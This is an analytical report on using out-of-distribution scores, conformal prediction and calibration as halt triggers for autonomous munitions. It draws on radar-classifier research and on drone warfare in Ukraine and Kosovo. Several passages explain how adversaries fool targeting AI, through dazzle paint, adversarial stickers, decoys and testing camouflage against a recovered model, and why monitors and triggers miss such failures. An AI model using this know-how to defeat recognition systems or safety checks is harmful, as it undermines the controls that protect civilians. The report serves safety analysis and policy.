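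A different vehicle of a type the network was trained on is even closer to the training data. MSTAR includes several individual vehicles of some types. In *Successive Embedding and Classification Loss for Aerial Image Classification* (2017), a network recognised 90.5% of images of the individual vehicles it had trained on and 84.1% of images of the others. Halting for every vehicle missing from the training data would be absurd, because that would include all the enemy's vehicles. The loss of six percentage points is still worth knowing about, and testers can measure it before approval.

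An input's distance from the training data is a poor guide to how serious a mistake would be. A crawler crane and a tank with an extra fuel drum may be equally close to the training images of a tank, but only the tank is a lawful target. A network learns features that separate the types in its training data, and nobody has designed those features to separate military objects from civilian ones.

The features a radar target classifier learns may not describe the vehicle. Shaya blanked out the middle of every MSTAR image, which removed the vehicle and left a 16-pixel frame of ground. A network trained on these frames still named the right vehicle type 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On ATRNet-STAR, a network trained in simple scenes scored 96.8% on other images from those scenes and 22.8% in new ones. Hiding the background raised accuracy in new scenes to 30.8%, so the background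 had been misleading the network.

An OOD score that uses the same features probably reacts to the ground as well. A tractor parked on the training field might then look familiar, and a known tank on new soil might look strange. Tests with held-out MSTAR types may have the same problem, since a score could flag a held-out vehicle by the grass around it. Developers could check this with Shaya's control by erasing the vehicles from the images. If the score still separates known from unknown types, it is reacting to the ground.

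### Searching a large scene

In all these experiments except the sea-clutter work, the researchers had already cropped the image to a single vehicle, whereas a weapon has to find the vehicle first. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic design, which Lincoln Laboratory, an American research centre, proposed in 1993. Pre-screening quickly discards areas that clearly contain no target, discrimination separates real objects from natural clutter in what remains, and classification identifies them.

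At a resolution of 0.3 m, the munition's 5 km square would fill about 17,000 of the 128-by-128-pixel tiles used in MSTAR experiments. A score that flagged 1% of ordinary tiles would raise about 170 flags in one pass. If any one flag could halt the mission, the munition would never attack. A designer would therefore apply the trigger only to the track that the munition has selected, and perhaps to its surroundings.

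That leaves the earlier steps unmonitored. If pre-screening discards a civilian lorry beside the target as clutter, the lorry never receives a score. Training can cause this, because people usually label only the known vehicles in training scenes, so the detector learns to treat everything else, including tractors, as background. *OSAD* (2024) is one attempt to detect unknown as well as known aircraft in SAR images. The trigger is also limited by image size. A 128-pixel tile is about 38 m across, so it would not include a house 60 m from the target.

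### OOD scores in a safety case

In civilian industries, engineers justify a dangerous system with a safety case, which is a documented argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, examines where out-of-distribution detection fits into a safety case. The argument holds only inside the operational design domain, the conditions the system was designed for, so the system needs a way to detect when it has left them.

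They note that a model can also fail inside the domain, either because developers had too little data on some part of it or because the model did not learn what the data contained. Their example is a system that reads traffic signs. The right-hand columns below apply the same division to the munition.

| Where the input lies | Traffic-sign example | Munition example | Chance that an OOD score reacts |
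|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the domain | A Chinese sign, for a car built for Europe | Snow on the ground | Good if the image changes a lot |
| Inside, with too little training data | A rare sign | A permitted radar with its antenna folded | Uncertain, since the image may resemble other training images |
| Inside, with enough data, but not learned | A sign that the model missed because of its training settings | A common view in which the network confuses a radar with a crane | Poor, since the image looks like the training data |

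The last row shows a serious gap, because an OOD score measures distance from the training images and these inputs are close to those images. Ordinary accuracy tests, which a halt trigger cannot replace, have to find such failures before approval.

Hodge and colleagues want monitoring to continue throughout a system's life. The system should log any evidence that an assumption in the safety case no longer holds, and developers should decide in advance how to respond to an alert, both immediately and when correcting the fault. The US directive's monitoring regime has a similar aim. OOD scores could supply much of the log, since a rising share of flagged images would suggest that the area or the enemy's equipment had changed, even if each flag were unreliable. The scores may be better suited to this than to halting single attacks, because averages over hundreds of images vary much less than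 a single score.

A safety case for the trigger itself would need to state a detection rate, and the evidence for one is thin. There are proven limits on what any such score can guarantee, and the relevant sample size is the number of unfamiliar types, not the number of images. Suppose testers hold out 12 vehicle types, take 250 images of each, and the trigger catches all 3,000. If the 12 were a random sample of the types the weapon will meet, the testers could be 95% confident only that the trigger would miss fewer than 22% of types. With three held-out types, as in the 2023 MSTAR test, the figure would be 63% even if the trigger missed none. Bringing it below 1% would take about 300 types without a miss, and MSTAR has ten.

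## Why a classifier cannot vouch for itself in new conditions

Holding out 300 vehicle types would show how often an out-of-distribution score misses an unfamiliar vehicle. But no check on a classifier's inputs can detect a change that leaves the image exactly as it was, and detection has proven limits even when the images differ.

### Two situations, one image

Suppose that only soldiers in a region drive a certain model of truck, and the munition's list of permitted targets includes that model. An aid agency then buys 40 of these trucks and drives them on the same roads, with the same paint and covered loads.

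The munition computes its label, confidence, OOD score and decision to halt from its sensor readings, so if the soldiers' truck and the aid workers' truck produce identical readings, it will attack both or neither. Choosing at random does not solve this. If the munition attacks with probability *a*, it wrongly spares the soldiers with probability 1 − *a* and wrongly attacks the aid workers with probability *a*, so the two error probabilities always add up to 1.

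Training the munition's classifier on more pictures of the truck would only raise its confidence. To protect the aid workers by halting, the munition would have to halt for every truck of that model, including the ones its owner wants to hit.

Usually the two situations differ a little. Statisticians measure the difference by the total variation distance, *d*, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two situations give to the same event. It is 0 if the situations are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The share of soldiers' trucks that the munition spares plus the share of aid trucks that it attacks is always at least 1 − *d*.

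If the agency paints an emblem on the roofs of three trucks in ten, *d* is 0.3. The other seven still look like the soldiers' trucks, so a munition that attacks 90% of the soldiers' trucks will attack at least 63% of the aid trucks.

### When OOD detection can be learned

In the truck example, the image stays the same but its correct label changes. OOD detection seems easier, since an unfamiliar type of object may look different. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that no algorithm can learn from familiar examples alone to detect every possible kind of unfamiliar input, but that some can if the possibilities are restricted.

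In their setting, a learner gets *n* labelled examples of familiar classes. Later, an unknown share π of the inputs is unfamiliar, and the learner should flag these. Let R_in(h) be the average loss of a rule *h* on familiar inputs and R_out(h) its average loss on unfamiliar ones. The overall risk is

R(h) = (1 − π) R_in(h) + π R_out(h).

Let H be the set of rules the learner can choose from, such as all the weight settings of one neural network. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is learnable if some algorithm's expected risk approaches that of the best rule in H as the number of training examples *n* grows, at a rate that holds for every situation considered.

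The training examples contain no information about π or about the unfamiliar inputs, so the algorithm has to choose a rule that suits all the possibilities at once. Fang and colleagues derive a condition that must hold for every π:

lowest possible R = (1 − π) × lowest possible R_in + π × lowest possible R_out.

Suppose one permitted radar in five stands under a tarpaulin, and a covered hay trailer, absent from the training data, looks identical. A rule that flags tarpaulins catches every trailer but wrongly halts for 20% of radars. A rule that ignores tarpaulins accepts every radar but misses every trailer. The first rule makes no errors on trailers and the second makes none on radars, so the right-hand side of the condition is zero. No rule avoids errors on both, so the left-hand side is the smaller of 0.2(1 − π) and π, and the condition fails.

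It is better to flag tarpaulins if trailers make up more than one object in six, and to ignore them if trailers are rarer. Pictures of radars cannot show how common trailers are. Fang and colleagues prove that learning fails whenever familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap like this and H contains a rule that is perfect on the familiar inputs and a rule that is perfect on the unfamiliar ones. OOD detection is therefore not learnable over all possible situations, unless every rule in H flags exactly the same inputs.

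Ranking inputs from familiar to unfamiliar and choosing the threshold later does not avoid the problem. AUROC, which measures the quality of a ranking, does not depend on π, but *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar impossibility results for it. The best ranking depends on which unfamiliar inputs arrive. If they are hay trailers, inputs with tarpaulins should rank as most suspicious, and if they are vehicles on snow, those with white ground should.

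Learning can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. The theorem for this case needs three assumptions:

- for every input, H contains a rule that flags it;
- H has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can divide into familiar and unfamiliar in every possible way;
- there is no upper limit on how many different inputs a rule in H can accept as familiar.

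A finite VC dimension normally means that a learner can generalise from examples to new data of the same kind, but it also means that no rule in H can divide the inputs in certain ways. If the true division is one of these, every rule in H misclassifies some inputs on one side or the other, and the best trade-off between the two kinds of error again depends on π.

Fully connected neural networks, the plainest kind, can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs that never overlap with familiar ones if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. This result guarantees only that the error will eventually shrink. The number of possible digital images is finite, but there are about 10^39,457 possible 128-by-128-pixel images with 256 brightness levels. If there is a single familiar class, the network must also be able to represent almost every possible way of dividing those images into familiar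 and unfamiliar, so it would have to be enormous.

A more useful result applies when a designer has a limited number of training datasets. Learning succeeds if and only if, for each dataset, one rule is close to the best on both the familiar data and every unfamiliar distribution that might come with it. Fang and colleagues say that OOD detection is learnable when unfamiliar images clearly differ in content and style from familiar ones. This fits the radar experiments, in which the inputs furthest from the training images were the easiest to flag. Fang and colleagues also advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

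*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxes the definition of learnability by letting the number of examples needed vary between situations. Even under this definition, OOD detection is not always learnable when familiar and unfamiliar inputs are completely separate.

OOD scores can still be useful. A designer can get a guarantee by assuming that some possibilities won't occur, but the guarantee holds only if the assumption is true. Designers of satellite receivers, for example, assume that only a few satellites are faulty.

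### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee for any classifier, even a bad one, if the new data resemble the old. It replaces the single label with a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, describe the simplest version for predicting numbers, and it works the same way for labels:

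1. Set aside *n* labelled images that played no part in training.
2. Score each one by how badly the classifier did, for example 1 minus the share it gave to the correct label.
3. Choose a permitted error rate α, and take the score in position (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest. This is the threshold.
4. For a new image, keep every label whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

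With 99 images and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.70, a label stays in the set when the classifier gives it at least 0.30. An image with 0.72 for "radar vehicle" and 0.25 for "truck" gets the set {radar vehicle}. An image with 0.55 for "radar vehicle" and 0.42 for "truck" gets both labels, and a munition designed to be cautious would halt.

If the new image comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the true label is in the set. This proof requires the images to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable.

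The permitted error rate of 10% applies to all the objects the munition examines, not to its attacks. If it examines 1,000 objects, about 100 of the sets may omit the true label. If it attacks only 60 of those objects, all 60 attacks could be mistakes without violating the guarantee. Reducing the permitted error rate to 1% would limit wrong attacks to about ten on average, but the sets would be larger and the munition would halt more often.

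Designers can also use the recipe to set a threshold on an out-of-distribution (OOD) score. Using 99 familiar images guarantees that the trigger will halt for at most 10% of familiar objects, but it doesn't guarantee how often the trigger will halt for unfamiliar ones.

### How the guarantee weakens

If the labelled images all come from one set of conditions and the new image comes from another, coverage can fall by at most the total variation distance between the two sets of conditions. Suppose nine in ten objects in a new area are like those in the tests and the tenth is of a kind that testers never photographed. The distance is 0.1, so the 90% guarantee falls to 80%.

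Barber and colleagues deal with the harder case in which conditions kept changing while the labelled images were being collected. They give image *i* a weight *wᵢ* between 0 and 1, with higher weights for images from conditions like the present ones. If the images are independent, their results imply that coverage falls by at most

Σ wᵢ (2dᵢ − dᵢ²) / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where *dᵢ* is the distance between the conditions of image *i* and the present ones.

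Suppose engineers have 900 images from summer, at a distance of 0.4 from today's conditions, and 99 from last week, at a distance of 0.02. The target is 90%.

| Weight on summer images | Weight on last week's images | Largest possible fall | Coverage still guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 58 points | 32% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 32 points | 58% |
| 0 | 1 | 4 points | 86% |

Ignoring the summer images gives the best guarantee but leaves only 99 scores to set the threshold. If every weight is zero, the prediction set contains every possible label, so coverage is perfect but the munition never attacks.

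These figures are lower limits, and actual coverage may be much higher. A change that does not affect the classifier's scores does not reduce coverage, so snow would make no difference if the classifier ignored the ground. But Barber and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, nobody can tell in advance whether coverage will be too low or too high.

In a test on records of Australian electricity use, ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed roughly on target. An electricity forecaster soon learns the true figure, so there are always recent labelled examples. A munition flying over the first snow of the year has no recent labelled examples in snow, and a strike may destroy the evidence of what the target was.

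The distance in the formula covers labels as well as images. If aid workers start using 30% of the trucks on a road, the distance is at least 0.3 even though every picture looks the same as before. The munition could not estimate this distance from its camera images, however many trucks it recorded.

### Confidence under shift

A softmax check, which halts when the classifier's confidence is low, works only if confidence falls when accuracy does. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 0.9 confidence are correct. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. If a munition's classifier outputs 94% confidence over snow but is right 60% of the time, its error there is 0.34.

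In an early large comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested several methods of estimating confidence on photographs distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. With every method, accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortion increased.

One popular correction, temperature scaling, divides the logits by a constant chosen on held-out familiar images. It worked well on familiar images and under slight distortion, but its calibration error grew considerably as the distortion increased. On advertising data, it did worse than no correction. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks was the most reliable method, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

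Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic changes, such as a new hospital scanner or wildlife cameras in new places. Models that started from large pretrained networks were better calibrated in the new conditions than models trained from scratch. Adding a few unrelated texture images to the calibration data also improved single models' calibration in the new conditions, but often worsened it on familiar data.

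Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three recent networks were underconfident on familiar photographs. When the photographs changed, confidence rose relative to accuracy, as it did in older networks. Because the recent networks had started out underconfident, this rise reduced their calibration error.

The improvement therefore comes from a margin of caution, which recalibrating on familiar data removes. Temperature scaling cut one recent network's calibration error on familiar photographs from 0.094 to 0.016, but it left another's error under the strongest distortions 0.034 higher than with no correction. Keeping the margin would cause a weapon to make some false halts in familiar conditions, and nobody knows beforehand how much margin a new place will require. The findings also did not fully carry over to medical images, where an older type of network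 had the best calibration.

The evidence closest to what a munition's camera sees is less encouraging. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image networks, about half of them pretrained on satellite or aerial pictures. It added simulated cloud to the test images and left the networks unchanged apart from a simple final layer.

| Simulated cloud | Average accuracy |
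|---|---|
| None | 84% |
| Third of five levels | 34% |
| Fifth level, covering the whole image | 15% |

Almost all the networks became overconfident. At the fifth level, their calibration errors ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. As conditions got worse, setting aside the least confident 10% of answers improved the accuracy of the rest by less and less, until the benefit disappeared. Temperature scaling made no useful difference. Another method roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images.

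The networks' calibration on clear images also barely predicted which would be best calibrated under cloud. A procurement officer who chose the classifier that was best calibrated on the test range would have learned little about how it would behave in cloud.

Networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images were more overconfident than those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the internal features of the satellite and aerial networks change too little when the image deteriorates, so their confidence barely changes. The evidence for this is a correlation, and one network had stable features without being overconfident.

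The results of Lehmann and colleagues conflict less with those of Roschewitz and colleagues than they seem to. Simulated cloud that hides most of the ground is a harsher test than a new scanner, and Roschewitz and colleagues retrained their pretrained networks for each task. Lehmann and colleagues did not test whether retraining reduces the overconfidence. Better networks will probably make fewer mistakes in new conditions. But calibration is measured as an average over many images, so a classifier could be well calibrated while giving every object the same probability, which would not help distinguish targets from civilian vehicles.

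### Learners that may decline to answer

Some theorems do give guarantees in new conditions. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves one for a learner that can decline to classify some inputs and that has unlabelled examples from the new conditions as well as labelled ones from the old.

Their algorithm trains a classifier *h* in the usual way. It then searches for another classifier from the same family that agrees with *h* on the old examples but often disagrees on the new ones. If it finds one, it declines to classify any input on which the two disagree, and it repeats the search until it finds no more.

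The method works if the correct rule belongs to the family and has not changed, because that rule is then one of the candidates. The correct rule agrees with *h* on almost all the old examples. If *h* made many mistakes on the new inputs it still answers, the correct rule would disagree with it there, and the search would continue. So once the search ends, *h* can be wrong on only a few of those inputs.

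The theorem limits the sum of the rate at which the learner declines familiar inputs and the rate at which it answers new inputs wrongly. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is √(D/*n*), where D is the VC dimension of the family and *n* is the number of examples of each kind. When conditions don't change, the limit on error in ordinary learning is about D/*n*. For a family with D = 100, reaching a limit of 1% takes about 10,000 examples in ordinary learning and about a million of each kind here. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the need for these extra examples is unavoidable.

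The classifier may decline to classify many of the new inputs. The rate at which it declines can be at most its rate on familiar inputs plus the total variation distance between the familiar and new input distributions. If it declines 1% of familiar inputs and the distance is 0.3, a munition could halt for up to 31% of objects in the new conditions.

In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on lower-case handwritten letters and tested it on a mixture of lower and upper case. A version of their algorithm kept its accuracy high, and the letters it declined to classify were mostly capitals.

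The computer scientist Adam Klivans and colleagues have studied a related approach since 2023, called testable learning with distribution shift. Their learner tests the unlabelled new examples as a group. If the test passes, the classifier will have a low error rate in the new conditions, as long as some rule of the type being learned does well both there and in the original conditions. If the test fails, the learner withholds the classifier. The test must pass when the inputs have not changed, but it may fail on a harmless change. The efficient tests cover fairly simple rules, such as a flat boundary between two classes, and training data that follow a known distribution such as a bell curve.

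| Method | What it needs from the new conditions | What a munition in flight has |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformal prediction | Recent images with correct labels | No labels |
| Learner that declines some inputs | Many unlabelled images, and an unchanged labelling rule | Images of perhaps a few dozen vehicles |
| Test of the whole change | Many unlabelled images, and some rule that works in both conditions | The same few dozen, and a classifier too complex for the known tests |

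The specification for the hypothetical munition allowed at most 50 vehicles in its search area. Even for a very simple family of classifiers with VC dimension D = 10, 50 examples give √(10/50) ≈ 0.45, which is too high to be a useful error rate. A neural network's VC dimension is many thousands of times larger.

A reconnaissance drone could collect thousands of pictures the day before, and engineers could run these methods on powerful computers at a base. A failed test would be a good reason not to launch, but passing would not rule out problems from snow that fell overnight.

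All of these methods would also miss the aid agency's trucks, because unlabelled pictures of the trucks match the training pictures and would pass any test. Goldwasser and colleagues explicitly assume that the correct label for a given input stays the same.

### Information from outside

Another sensor helps the munition tell the soldiers' trucks from the aid workers' only if it records something that differs between them. An infrared camera would show the same warm engine in both, but a receiver might pick up military radio signals if the soldiers are using their radios.

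Intelligence can help without any new sensor. If the aid agency tells the army which trucks it has bought and which roads they use, planners can remove that model from the target list or exclude those roads. People on the ground could also stop trucks at random. If they stop 59 and find soldiers in all of them, commanders can be 95% confident that aid workers drive fewer than 5% of the trucks. Like any check before launch, this result starts to go out of date immediately.

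A person who sees only what the classifier sees is no better placed than the classifier to notice its errors. The US policy group ARI argued in 2026 that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment will give confident wrong answers in another, and that neither operators nor current systems can reliably notice this at the time. It recommends that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with exceptions such as urgent defence. The delay would give operators time to use other information but would not supply any, so an operator who sees only a box marked "military truck, 94%" would have no more evidence after five seconds than after one.

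Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* reports on a study by Arthur Holland Michel of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. He told the magazine that if a drone wrongly assessed that an area held few civilians, soldiers who acted on the assessment would not necessarily know it was wrong. According to the article, soldiers can look out for an error that testing has revealed, such as a camera mistaking trees for civilians. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of radiators for people, and this never happened in testing, they have no reason to doubt it until after the shooting.

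People can sometimes get more information than a classifier from the same image. In a 2020 demonstration that the article describes, a company's targeting software marked a person walking in a car park and a tree as identical targets. Anyone watching the video could see that one of them was a tree. Showing operators the image as well as the label is therefore worthwhile. The Patriot officers who held their fire in 2003 had likewise checked the flight data rather than relying on the missile symbol alone.

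Even the raw video would not help identify the aid agency's trucks, because an experienced analyst would see ordinary military trucks. The attack would stop only if the agency's message reached someone who could still call it off.

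## Decoys, camouflage and altered vehicles in the Ukraine war

Unlike the aid agency that bought a military model of truck, an enemy means to mislead, and will look for whatever a weapon's recognition software handles worst. Exploiting those weaknesses creates an adversary-driven distribution shift, a difference between the tests and the battlefield that an opponent causes on purpose.

Camouflage is harder to prepare for than snow because the enemy chooses it. An average success rate across test conditions is therefore a poor guide to how well a weapon will recognise its targets. Suppose testers try a munition against trucks in 12 paint schemes and it recognises 11 of them, a success rate of 92%. If the enemy finds out which scheme the software misses and paints every truck that way, the rate falls to zero, although the testers made no mistake.

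### Decoys, sheds and stripes

In August 2022, six months into the full-scale war, Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that wooden decoys of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher, had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The count is Ukraine's own, and Ukraine had an interest in publicizing the decoys' success. A US diplomat told the paper that Russia had claimed to hit more HIMARS launchers than the United States had sent, possibly because Russian crews were counting decoys.

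Improvised armour incidentally changes a vehicle's outline. In April 2024 Russian tanks began to attack under large sheet-metal sheds that protect them against small explosive drones. The sheds hide the turret and most of the hull, which make a tank easy to recognise. Photographs confirm that these "turtle tanks" exist but do not show how many Russia has built.

Satellite pictures from 2023 showed car tyres on the wings of Russian bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in September 2024 that many computer vision models have trouble recognising an aircraft with tyres on it.

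The clearest case is the vivid stripes that appeared on Russian trucks in June 2026, as Ukraine stepped up AI-assisted strikes on supply vehicles. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, explains in UT Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution" for the classifier. The lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) compares the stripes to the patterns that broke up the silhouettes of ships in the First World War.

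Humphreys told RFE/RL that a person can easily see through the disguise, but developers would have to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of painted vehicles. The Russians could then change the paint, he said. They may already be doing so, as Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* describes newer pictures of trucks with black-and-white swirls. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that supports military technology, said that Russian forces continuously test new camouflage and Ukraine continuously adapts.

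Humphreys's point is a judgement about how classifiers behave, and neither army has an interest in publishing how many striped trucks survive. Experiments show that such effects are possible. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car, and the classifier they had targeted misread the sign in 84.8% of the frames. However, they knew exactly how that classifier worked, and an army painting trucks usually does not know this about the enemy's classifier.

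People can sometimes fool a detector without knowing its software. Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) recounts a DARPA test in which engineers spent six days training a detector on US Marines walking around it. The engineers then asked eight Marines to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded, two of them by hiding under a cardboard box.

### What the drones recognise

Whether paint matters depends on the drone's software. Both sides have used machine vision at scale only for the final approach, after an operator has chosen the target, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. Russia's cheap Molniya drone is typical. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes how an operator locks it on to a target, and the software then follows a contrasting, moving patch of the image even if jamming cuts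 the radio link. About 2,200 Molniya-2 launches were reported in September 2025 alone.

This kind of homing tracks a striped truck, a decoy or a tractor only as a patch of contrast. It does not classify objects, so it has no model of familiar vehicles to compare an unfamiliar one with. A trigger based on unfamiliar inputs would need a second program.

Russia's V2U is different because it reportedly chooses its own targets. It is a propeller-driven loitering munition with a warhead of about 3 kg. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates the drone's first known combat use to February 2025, in the Sumy region. By mid-May Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert who has inspected recovered drones. CSIS reports that the V2U's computer runs YOLOv5, a publicly available network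 that finds objects in images. Drones that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had modems for contact with an operator, but those from October and November had none, so a halt trigger on the later version could only end the attack, not refer the decision to an operator.

There is no public figure for how often the V2U attacks the wrong thing. Beskrestnov reported the best-known incident in May 2025. He said seven V2Us circled over the village of Velykyi Burluk, then dived at vehicles near a parcel office and at people in a market. CSIS says they had left a preplanned mission to do so. Long War Journal suggests that the software may not reliably tell military from civilian targets, or that its developers may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers on both sides use them.

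Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* says that armoured vehicles are easy to recognise because they look so distinctive, but that a drone could hardly identify a civilian car as a soldier's without seeing people in uniform get in. It adds that outsiders do not know what Russia trained the V2U to engage. Without knowing that, an observer cannot say whether the attack on the village was a recognition error, a missed anomaly or the software working as intended.

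The same doubt applies to the strike on a filling station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. Meduza reports that Ukrainian examiners found an Nvidia minicomputer and a camera in the wreckage of the Molniya drone, but no antenna. According to The Insider, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a US think tank, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. The examiners believe that an operator sends such a drone towards a place such as a filling station, where it picks out an object it has been trained to recognise, such as a propane tank. If so, the drone probably did what its operator wanted, and there was no error for a halt trigger to correct.

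The examiners could also read the minicomputer's contents, because nobody had encrypted them. They found code showing which kinds of target the drone was trained to attack, along with pictures of the terrain. An army that recovers a working recognition model could test paint schemes against it on a computer before painting any trucks. It would then have much the same access to the model it wants to fool as Eykholt's team had.

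Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a manufacturer's account of a single Ukrainian test near Bakhmut two years earlier, in which ten quadcopters instructed to destroy everything they encountered killed two Russian soldiers. Disguise could hardly have helped the soldiers, because the instructions did not depend on recognising them as soldiers.

### How often developers retrain

Neither side appears to publish a retraining schedule, but both have organised themselves to retrain their models quickly. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian firms prefer small models trained on small datasets, partly because they can update them quickly as the battlefield changes. In March 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry offered Ukrainian and allied companies access to millions of combat videos, including recordings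 of targets taking evasive action (DroneXL, 2026).

CSIS describes a Russian system, Mushtra-E, that automates the whole cycle of collecting and checking images, retraining a neural network and reinstalling it. One version is for units in the field. The system's existence does not prove that units use it, because its maker, the drone company Kronshtadt, has often promised more than it delivered.

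The title of UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* gives the Ukrainian military's view of the pace of change. Vehicle paint can change faster, since repainting a truck takes about a day. Collecting thousands of pictures of the new pattern depends on how long drones take to encounter it.

### Tanks claimed and tanks found in Kosovo

Retraining on combat footage assumes that someone knows what each image shows. NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, which investigators examined on the ground afterwards, is a warning that this assumption can be wrong. Yugoslav forces had hidden their vehicles in villages and under trees, and had built decoys.

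| Source of the count | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO review, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Yugoslav army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

The first two rows give the number of vehicles NATO believed it had hit, while Newsweek's figure is a count of wrecks, based on data from the team that searched for them. A British minister's answer in Hansard (2000) helps reconcile the figures. Of the 93 tanks and self-propelled guns in NATO's review, investigators had physical evidence that 26 were destroyed, including 14 tanks.

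The Independent reported what became of all 181 claimed strikes on such vehicles.

| Result of the review | Claims |
|---|---|
| Wreck found | 26 |
| No wreck, but several sources supported the claim | 67 |
| Duplicate report of the same hit | 19 |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 |
| Decoy | 9 |

Investigators thus found a wreck for one claim in seven. Decoys accounted for at least nine of the claims, or 5%, and the share would be 38% if every unconfirmed claim had also been a decoy. Some of the 67 supported claims could be decoys too, since a convincing model would appear as a tank in both the pilot's report and the cockpit video.

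Wrecks may also be missing because Yugoslav forces removed damaged vehicles before investigators arrived in July. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000), by a consultant to the US Air Force on the campaign's analysis, argues that they took these vehicles home on about a hundred heavy transporters. *Disjointed War*, a study by the research organisation RAND, doubts this because the search team found no drag marks and RAND saw no reason for an army to risk recovering vehicles beyond repair. RAND's argument seems stronger for destroyed tanks than for damaged ones, which could have driven away after repairs. NATO may therefore have hit many more vehicles than the number of wrecks suggests.

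A Yugoslav official told The Independent, for *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato*, that missile crews fired and then put mock-ups where the batteries had been, for when NATO returned. If that is true, NATO's information about the location was correct but out of date.

A developer who used the 181 claims as training labels would have labelled at least nine decoys as tanks. Ukraine's archive is far larger and drones often film their targets up close, so its labels are probably better. But a decoy that fools the person labelling the video will enter the training set as a real vehicle, and the next model will be more confident than the last that such decoys are real.

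### Decoys, disguises and the halt trigger

A good decoy does not set off a halt trigger. It resembles the training images, so its out-of-distribution score stays low, and the time, place and target type are within their limits. A decoy transmitter beside it can make the radio signal match the camera image. If loitering munitions search an area containing four real radars and 12 equally convincing decoys, three in four attacks will hit a decoy, and every log will show a normal engagement.

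Striking a decoy mainly wastes a munition, but the enemy also chooses where the decoy stands. A strike on a plywood radar beside a farmhouse can kill the people in the house. The limit on buildings near the target that planners wrote into the munition's specification would still work, because it does not depend on whether the radar is real.

A disguise has the opposite effect on the trigger, and the truck's owner benefits however the software responds.

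| Response to a striped truck | What the munition does | What its operators learn |
|---|---|---|
| The software detects no vehicle | Flies on | Nothing |
| It confidently labels the truck "bus" | Flies on, because buses are not on the list | The log shows an ordinary bus |
| It labels the truck "truck", with a high score for unfamiliarity | Halts | They receive a picture of the new paint, if there is a link |

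In the last row, the enemy has deliberately provoked a halt by painting stripes on a truck. The trigger has worked correctly, since nobody tested the munition against striped trucks, but the truck escapes. The effect on the attack depends mostly on the radio link. If the link works, the operator can recognise the striped truck in the picture and approve the attack within seconds, but otherwise the munition has to abort. Paint and jamming are therefore much more effective together than separately. A second sensor that detects heat might help, since stripes do not hide a warm engine, but cross-checks between sensors cause false halts of their own.

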